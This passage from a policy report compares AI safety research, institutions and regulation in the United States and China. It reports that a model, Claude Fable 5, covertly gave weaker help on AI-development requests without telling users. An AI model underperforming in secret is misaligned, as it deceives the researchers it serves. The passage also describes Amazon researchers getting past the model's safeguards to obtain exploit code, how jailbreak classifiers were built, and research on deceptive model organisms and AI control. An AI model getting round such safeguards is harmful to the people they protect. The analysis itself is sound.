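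If citations were spread evenly, 10% of each country's articles would be in this highly cited group. The share is 13.9% for the United States (1,643 of 11,829) and 13.5% for China (916 of 6,772), a difference too small to be meaningful given the classifier's error rate. The United States has 1.75 times as many articles as China and 1.79 times as many highly cited ones, so it leads in highly cited work almost entirely because it publishes more. Britain is close behind both countries at 12.7%, and Germany is about average.

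However, the measure does not reflect how many citations each country's highly cited articles receive. American ones average 235, compared with 189 for British ones and 172 for Chinese ones. Australia's 19.4% also illustrates how a few well-known research groups can make a big difference to a small country's score.

Besides, citations show which papers other researchers use. An engineer who builds a safeguard into a chatbot does not have to cite anything.

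### Company papers

ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes six American ones: Google (363), Microsoft (326), IBM (241), Amazon (194), Meta (124) and Nvidia (83). Their articles add up to 1,331, about 11% of the American total. The three Chinese companies, Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Baidu (76), add up to 363, about 5% of the Chinese total. Bosch of Germany, with 93, is the only European company on the list.

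These percentages are rough. An article that Google and Microsoft write together counts twice in the companies' sum but only once in the American total, so joint work makes the percentage too high. The list also omits every company with fewer than 76 articles, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the percentage too low. Adding five Chinese companies with 75 articles each, and no American ones, would raise China's share to 11% and close the gap. Microsoft is counted as American but has a large laboratory in Beijing, so some of its articles may have no author in the United States.

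The prediction of a wider gap between research and products in China is based on the assumption that Chinese companies have fewer safety researchers than American ones. The company figures weakly support that assumption.

Company papers also get more attention than their number suggests. A third of Google's safety articles are highly cited (119 of 363), compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's (126 of 646). Tsinghua has 145 highly cited safety articles, more than any other organisation, and they make up a quarter of its safety articles. China's strength in published safety research therefore lies in a leading university, while Chinese companies are much less prominent.

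### A narrower count for China

Most of the papers ETO counts have little to do with the risks of the most capable models. Concordia AI, which helped write the Chinese guidance for open-weight developers, tracks a narrower group of papers on frontier AI safety. It released its *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* report on 14 July, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers published 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It also reports that Concordia identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Scarce funding for independent work may be one reason those groups stay there. The Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one paper in ten.

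Growth looks even faster from an earlier starting point. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia's spring report, found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months and named 11 key groups. Output therefore almost quadrupled in about two years. Comparing single months is risky, however, because researchers often finish papers just before conference deadlines, and April 2026 may have been unusually busy.

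Fifteen papers a month is about a tenth of what ETO's figures imply for China in 2024, so the choice of definition affects the count far more than any of the classifier's errors. Because Concordia's figures cover only China, they cannot show whether the country is catching up with the United States in frontier safety.

### What companies and universities study

The total number of papers also reveals little about their subjects. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, classifies by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal parameters how it reasons.

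Only one paper was about "model organisms", small models that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception. None was mainly about dangers from several AI systems interacting, or about "control", which means keeping a model harmless even if it is trying to do something its developer does not want.

Delaney and colleagues then asked how research on each topic would help companies improve their reputation, comply with regulation and make more useful products. Companies have good reason to study human feedback because it also improves their products. They have less reason to study model organisms, since demonstrating deception in a model may attract regulation, and the study could be used in a later lawsuit as evidence that the company knew of the danger. This fits the prediction that practices which please customers need less help from governments.

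Some of the pattern comes from how the papers were collected. The dataset includes only papers that were on a company's website or had a first author from one of the companies, and searches of preprints relied on words in the title. DeepMind's "Melting Pot", a set of tests for cooperation among AI systems, did not qualify. So the count of zero for research on interacting systems does not mean that nobody at these companies was working on it.

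*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five American-owned AI companies with six American universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Each institution is credited according to its share of each paper's authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half an OpenAI paper. This avoids the double counting in ETO's tables.

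Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. If anything, the dataset understates the companies' influence, because it has no citation data for OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, compared with 78,858 for all the generative AI papers from the six universities combined.

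Strauss and colleagues also looked for research on what happens after AI systems are released. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found 53 university papers and 8 company papers on misinformation. They found none on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, even though Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm. The shortage is probably real, but they may have missed some papers because they searched titles and abstracts for set terms, which included "addictive" but no word for relationships.

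Their explanation is that companies have records of how people use their products but little reason to publish bad news, while university researchers cannot get those records. More money for universities would not solve that problem unless researchers also got access to the data.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) is broader than these earlier studies but covers only conferences. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Its definition of safety is narrower than ETO's, with separate categories for fairness and reliability. Safety papers rose from 9 (0.3% of the total) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026, before the last of that year's conferences had taken place.

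Most of the growth came from outside established safety organisations. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a link to a specialist organisation or funder on the project's list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers over the whole period. Control and model organisms, two of the topics that Delaney and colleagues found to be scarce in company research, were also rare at these conferences, with 9 and 5 papers respectively. But much safety work appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts, where these topics may be more common. The project also does not break down its counts by country.

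Company researchers often contribute to safety papers led by other institutions. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had authors on 107. For AI research in general, however, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that university and company researchers write preprints together much less often than they would if co-authors were matched at random. Researchers usually write with nearby colleagues, so this gap is less telling than the finding that the two groups did not mix much more as research teams grew. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly few joint papers, but noted that researchers constantly move between universities and companies. In the United States, hiring may therefore be a more important link than joint research.

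### Where AI researchers work

Where researchers live matters because they take unwritten know-how with them when they change jobs. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, examined researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 5,823 papers had 25,677 authors, and the study traced the careers of more than 10,000 of them from their first degree to their current employer.

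The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that China's share of top AI researchers rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The main reason is that more of those with a first degree from China stay there to work. 69% now do, up from 57% in 2022, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research.

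Less than a year earlier, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) had described enduring American strength built on Chinese talent. Both findings can be true, because researchers who moved to America years ago may have stayed even as recent graduates increasingly choose jobs in China.

For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved in the opposite direction, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). This imbalance persists despite the special visas and research grants described in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). Foreign recruits are therefore unlikely to bring safety practices into Chinese companies. Published papers and Chinese researchers with experience abroad are more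 likely to do so.

Europe is losing ground in AI talent. It keeps 60% of its own, compared with 89% for the United States, and Stan reports that Oxford and ETH Zurich are no longer among the top employers. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes Britain's share of the world's AI researchers as small. A safety institute in London has to compete with Google DeepMind for this limited pool.

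These studies count AI researchers of every kind without showing how many work on safety, and the totals depend heavily on who qualifies. China has about 1.2 times as many top researchers as the United States by the Carnegie measure. Figures from the data company Digital Science, also reported by the Chinese news site ifeng.com, show 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than three to one.

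Counts of conference authors also leave out people who have stopped publishing. Google employed more of the Carnegie study's elite researchers than any other institution in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST held the top three places. Google may have lost researchers, other institutions may have grown faster, or many of Google's researchers may still work there but no longer write conference papers.

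### Unpublished company work

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general decline in companies' public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They mention two possible reasons: DeepMind may be holding back work that could help competitors, and it has moved from pure research towards building Google's Gemini models.

Companies have further reasons not to publish safety research. As Delaney and colleagues point out, a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, which gives the company a reason to hide it from rivals. Explaining how a safeguard works can help people defeat it. Some results might matter for national security, and sometimes staff do not want to spend weeks writing a paper. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, but defences against attack are often safer to keep private, so interpretability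 probably makes up a smaller share of companies' research than of their published papers.

The databases can miss even work that companies publish. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, and had to collect them from the company's website. They left out system cards, although these contain many of the safety tests that developers run.

ETO says it cannot know how much research stays hidden, and the effect on its figures could be large. If the six American companies on its list published only half of their safety studies, counting the rest would raise their share of American safety research from 11% to about 20%. If the three Chinese companies also published half, their share of Chinese safety research would rise from 5% to about 10%, and the American share would still be twice as large. But if the Chinese companies published only a fifth, their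 share would reach about 22%, and the apparent difference between the two countries would disappear.

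## Case study: the United States

Much of the most-cited American AI safety research comes from the companies that train the most capable models. A safety researcher at one of these companies can take a finding directly to the people who build the product. Everyone else needs a link to the company. Universities supply it with staff, donors pay outsiders to test its models, rivals may exchange findings with it, and the government can ask to see a model or restrict who uses it.

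### Universities

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about a fifth of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2004, and about 70% did by 2020. Hiring on this scale gives companies people who can understand academic safety research, but leaves fewer people outside to check the companies' work.

The same article describes a growing gap in computing power. In 2021, companies' models were on average 29 times the size of universities' models. American civilian agencies budgeted $1.5 billion for AI that year, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. That comparison overstates the gap in research spending, because the company figure covers every country and every kind of AI spending.

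Open-weight models now let academics study systems close to the frontier, but academics still lack computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. Storing them at four bits each takes 1.5 terabytes of memory, more than a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips holds, and retraining the model would take several times as much. The National AI Research Resource, a federal programme, gives academics some computing time. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) created an operations centre for the programme. Two public universities in California and Texas will run the centre, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). Better administration will help, but academics also need more chips.

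Federal grants have been unreliable. In 2023 the NSF awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, through a programme partly funded by a private donor, Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 the agency cancelled grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants for work on misinformation, which companies were already neglecting. The White House then asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by 57%, though it wanted to protect AI research. Congress instead gave the agency about $8.75 billion, roughly 3% less than the year before.

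Academics also use commercial models in their research, so changes in company policy can affect their work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), but the affected users were probably concentrated among people who build or study such models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

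### Donors and the testers they fund

Philanthropy pays for a good deal of safety work that neither companies nor federal agencies fund. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is among the largest donors. It has supported university laboratories, nonprofits and MATS, a training programme in Berkeley that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Some mentors work at frontier developers, which later hire some of the trainees, so philanthropy covers part of the cost of training company staff.

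METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, also depends on donations. It does not charge developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models. METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and OpenAI answered some questions about the model's training. However, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, which gave the company a say in what the public learned from the evaluation.

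Donor money can also bring conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. Nonprofits with several unconnected donors would be less open to suspicion, but few donors give to this field on that scale.

### The federal testing body

CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, has more access to models than most nonprofits do. Developers let it test models before release and often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that it can measure what the underlying model can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of still-unreleased models. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic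 and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

All of these agreements are voluntary. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) describes an early worry that such institutes could become too friendly to the industry because they need good relations with companies to get access to models. By late 2026 the greater concern was CAISI's relationship with the White House. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that the director of NIST took over temporarily. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as tiny, still without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research, with its staff reporting to the White House.

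If CAISI shares its findings only with the developer, that developer can fix its model, but other companies and universities learn nothing. A bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise its funding passed the House science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal mandate might make CAISI harder to sideline, but would not necessarily lead it to publish more.

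The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the leading role to agencies other than NIST, which has only a consultative role. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would help the government choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Because the threshold depends on hacking, a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the framework.

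### A classifier on its way into a product

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week after the order. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

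The safeguard at issue was a classifier that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's researchers had published a version of the method in January 2025. They wrote rules about forbidden and acceptable content, had a language model generate examples from the rules, and trained classifiers on those examples. In an automated test, the share of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic was using the method in a product, Claude Opus 4, less than four months after publication.

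Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company used classifiers against hacking. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes attacks harder to disguise but frustrates programmers with legitimate questions.

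Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government imposed the controls after it learned of their report. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models could find the vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon technique had exposed only routine defensive work within the safety margin.

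Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

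A university team could have discovered the same weakness but would have struggled to fix it. Training a good classifier takes examples of how attackers and ordinary programmers phrase their requests, and the most realistic examples are in Anthropic's records. The team would also have had to run the classifier alongside Fable 5 and count the legitimate requests it blocked, and Anthropic would have had to accept that these blocks would annoy customers. Without Anthropic's help, the team could have trained a classifier on invented examples and published it for other developers to try.

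This case supports the prediction that practices a developer devises itself reach its products sooner. The June repair was also fast partly because Anthropic could not sell access to its best model until it had satisfied government officials. The 2025 version reached a product quickly without that pressure.

### Voluntary access or licensing?

OpenAI soon changed its plans too, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events effectively turned a voluntary programme into a licensing system, because every developer could see what had happened to Anthropic. The centre is on the political left, but the Foundation for American Innovation,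 a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The administration rejects this description. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. But CNBC's report, which ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which organisations got early access.

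According to the legal journal Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing through the June order, which cites no statute for it. Export controls do rest on a statute, so the government can keep the testing programme formally voluntary while holding those controls in reserve. Whether that amounts to licensing depends on how often the government uses them, and so far there is one clear instance.

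The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the British institute, which relies on developers' consent. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent support for the licensing argument.

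Secrecy limits what other developers can learn from the arrangement, and they cannot build their safeguards to a standard they have not seen. Good practices are therefore likely to stay with the leading developers, as Ergas's account of mission-oriented policy would suggest.

Government pressure has sometimes worked against caution. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Within a few months, the government had acted against the same company for being too strict about one kind of use and too lax about another. The division of responsibilities may change again. In October, the White House set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with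 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

### State disclosure laws

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier safety framework and explain publicly how they assessed each new model for catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

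The California law does not require specific safeguards or outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026. The law probably works mainly through embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits. But it covers every large developer at once, which neither a charity nor a voluntary agreement can do.

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter federal policy. In December 2025 the president signed an order directing White House advisers to seek federal legislation that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws by March 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, California's and Colorado's laws were likely targets, but companies would presumably still prepare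 to comply with state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers' duties continue unless Congress or a court removes them.

### Cooperation between rivals

Rival developers know each other's problems better than most outsiders do. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found, for example, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

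In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legal commitment to test each other's AI. The Information first reported the talks in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through the interface that software developers use, but not to unreleased models, and neither would have kept the other's data. The talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the idea for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). That article, written for investors, relies on other outlets' reporting.

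Ehsan suggests several reasons why lawyers might advise against such a deal. A competitor that tests a model learns its weaknesses and could train a cheaper model on its answers. And if a company releases a model after a rival warns it of a danger, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. The first two objections seem weak because the deal covered only models that were already on sale and barred the companies from keeping data. The third is more persuasive because Fable 5 had spent eighteen days off the market after another company's researchers reported a flaw that Anthropic considered minor. But the companies may have dropped their deal before that happened, and nobody has said publicly that they dropped it because of liability.

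Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, is another possible obstacle. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow development of the most advanced AI. He asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, along with Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, publicly agreed with the proposals that day. Six days later four chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, arguing that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

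The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, and public expressions of support may not be enough. Their complaint also concerns the pace of development. A joint slowdown could delay better products, whereas telling a rival about a jailbreak leaves customers with the same products or safer ones. Whichever side wins, the suit may not settle whether companies are allowed to test each other's models.

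There is little evidence so far that antitrust law has stopped safety cooperation. Amodei evidently thought the legal risk was real. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

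A bill from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff would remove some of the doubt by letting companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. A wider exemption has powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to stifle competition.

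### For and against in-house research

In-house researchers' biggest advantage is access:

| Who examines the model | What they can examine | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Most academics | Released models, with safeguards on | The company's terms of use |
| METR, for GPT-5 | The model, about four weeks before release | OpenAI's approval of the report |
| CAISI | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | Voluntary agreements |
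| Anthropic and OpenAI, under the abandoned deal | Each other's released models | No keeping of the other's data |
| The developer's own researchers | The model, its safeguards and records of use | Management's permission |

Their other advantage is speed, as the two classifier episodes show. Outside researchers would have had to negotiate for access that Anthropic's staff already had, and the company could reassign engineers as soon as it decided the problem was urgent.

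One argument against in-house research is that companies choose what to study and publish. Delaney and colleagues argued that companies have reasons to avoid subjects such as models deliberately trained to deceive. Even a detailed disclosure can be hard to check. Anthropic, for example, says that CAISI found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong" and that the Amazon technique exposed nothing new. Both statements may well be true, but Anthropic had much to gain from them. Bove notes that the company was preparing to go public and that its dispute with the government threatened those plans. If CAISI published its own results, outsiders would not have to rely on Anthropic's account of them.

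Commercial pressure is harder to assess because it can either strengthen or weaken safeguards. Fable 5's wide safety margin annoyed customers, and Anthropic accepted this before the government intervened. Anthropic said that the margin let it offer the model's other abilities to the public, so the safeguard also served a commercial purpose. Anthropic chose the hidden limits on AI research without consulting the people affected, then changed them within two days of release because users objected. Public criticism improved the policy, but users could object only because the system card had disclosed the limits.

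Outside researchers are most useful where a company has missed something or would prefer not to look. Amazon's team found a gap that Anthropic's enlarged safety team had left open, and Anthropic, which had access to the model and classifiers, then closed it. But Amazon is a large company and one of Anthropic's partners. A university group or small nonprofit that found the same gap might have had more trouble getting anyone to act on it. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports, but Anthropic still decides which reports deserve a fix.

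## Case study: China

In the United States, the researchers with the best access to a leading model usually work for its developer. In China, private companies train most of the leading models, but universities host most of the groups that Concordia AI considers important in frontier safety research, and state-backed laboratories do much of the remaining research. A Chinese safety finding therefore often has to pass from one organisation to another before it can change a product. Several official channels could carry it, but the government built the strongest of them to control what chatbots say.

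### Tsinghua, two state laboratories and CAICT

Tsinghua University in Beijing has close connections to both companies and the government. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, heads an institute there whose undergraduate "Yao Class" sends graduates to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Xue Lan, who runs a Tsinghua institute on emerging technology policy, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, leads the university's centre for international security. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to party leaders, and that university presidents are generally party officials. Tsinghua professors may therefore reach officials through colleagues and engineers through former students, but these connections give them no right to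 examine a company's unreleased models.

Some of these people worry about the most extreme risks. Yao told a large AI conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua professor, expects human-level AI to take another 15 to 20 years. But he thinks the danger of people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons has already risen from low to medium, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

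The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) anchor AI research in their cities, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* They overlap with the universities; for example, Huang Tiejun, whom Logogram names as BAAI's head, is also a professor at Peking University. Both laboratories also test models. Singer and colleagues describe a wide range of tests at these laboratories and at CAICT, from checks for content that might damage China's image to checks on whether a model could help somebody make dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality of this testing is sometimes unclear. The United States has put BAAI on a trade blacklist, which makes foreign cooperation harder.

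CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is probably the closest of the four to the companies because of the alliance it leads. It has also worked with the security services. Its 2025 report on safety governance had four authors, whose affiliations *ChinAI #343* lists as CAICT, the alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. However, the industry ministry's main job is to help industry grow, so CAICT tests the products of companies that the ministry wants to succeed.

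### The China AI Safety and Development Association

These four institutions and several others launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. The association had published little about itself, so Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to work out what it was.

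The association was a coalition of existing organisations and appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its main purpose was to represent China in talks abroad, and its second was to advise the government. Members that already tested models continued to do so separately, and the association showed few signs of starting its own testing.

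The network form meant that the government did not have to choose among the several groups that seemed to be bidding during 2024 to become China's national institute. New institutes had appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and more than one website purported to represent a Chinese safety institute. Singer and colleagues were puzzled that the network included the China Center for Information Industry Development, a ministry body that coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. They suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry.

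Severe risks are prominent in the association's work abroad. Its launch document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". But "safety" comes before "development" only in the English version of its name, and the Chinese version reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the government's support probably comes more from a wish to take part in global discussions than from fear of catastrophe. The evidence for the association's influence at home is weaker. Interviews are a sensible way to study such a quiet organisation, but people who helped to build it have reason to overstate its importance. The study also leaves the association's exact relationship with the government unclear.

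The association does not appear to have acquired a testing role since the study came out in June 2025. Other bodies have taken on more of the domestic work. CAICT widened its tests in February 2026, and the standards committee TC260 set up an AI safety group in March. Singer and colleagues had suggested treating Shanghai's World AI Conference as a sign of how seriously China's leaders took the subject. AI Safety in China reports that President Xi attended it for the first time in July 2026. His attendance is good evidence that he considers AI important, but it reveals little about the association's importance.

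### Registration and tests before release

China's 2023 rule on generative AI gives officials their strongest control over AI companies. Companies must assess the safety of any public chatbot that could influence opinion and register with the Cyberspace Administration. According to Singer and colleagues, these assessments focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. TC260 wrote a technical standard for the assessments, which cover bias, privacy breaches and political control of the answers. An early draft of the standard also mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception by AI systems and help with biological weapons.

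*Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, describes China's testing requirements as stronger than any in the United States and roughly equal to the testing that leading American companies do voluntarily. The comparison is fair on legal force but less helpful on severe risks, which are not the main focus of the tests.

Even so, the system gives Chinese companies practice that might be useful later. They have had to write test questions, measure how often a model refuses to answer them and show the results to officials. Adding questions about pathogens or cyberattacks would need no new agency and perhaps no new law.

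A larger gap is that these requirements apply to consumer products, so a company can satisfy the regulator with filters around its chatbot even if its open-weight model circulates without them. In 2025, TC260 acknowledged part of this problem in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The Carnegie Endowment welcomed the warning but found the remedy unsatisfying, because the framework only recommended better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

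Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, propose a permanent centre to assess open models and sort them by ability and by how far they are likely to spread. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in ability could quickly change that.

Some binding rules don't fit neatly under either political control or catastrophe. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, which took effect in July. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the final version was softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children. Chinese regulators can evidently make companies address a harm that has little to do with politics, at least when parents can see it.

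### Standards and frameworks from TC260

TC260 drafts national standards, so it can turn a research result into an instruction that engineers can follow. Before March 2026, a special group handled most of its AI safety work alongside other new technologies such as quantum computing. The new AI safety group has a narrower task and is led by a researcher, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

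None of his four vice-chairs comes from a company that trains a leading model. The group's leaders are therefore well placed to bring in research from the state laboratories but may know less about what happens when a company tries to apply it.

TC260's published priorities for 2026 are practical and include the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), guardrails, data protection, AI companions, and ways of grading the security of AI applications. The list does not name loss of control or biological weapons. Work on agents and guardrails could still reduce both dangers, and TC260 may have chosen the subjects on which it could agree standards soonest.

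The committee's frameworks are broader. The voluntary first version, from 2024, already discussed loss of human control and help with biological and chemical weapons, along with bias and misinformation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration uses the yearly updates to keep its influence without issuing new binding laws. The companion rule, which came later, is an exception, but the argument still fits how the regulator treats the most capable models.

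A framework needs detailed standards to affect engineers' work, and these standards have come more slowly than the frameworks. TC260 published a plan for them in January 2025, four months after the first framework. By April 2026 it had not updated the plan to match the second framework, which was then seven months old. The third framework followed in September 2026, shortly before President Xi met President Trump. This supports the prediction that documents spread faster than the conduct they describe.

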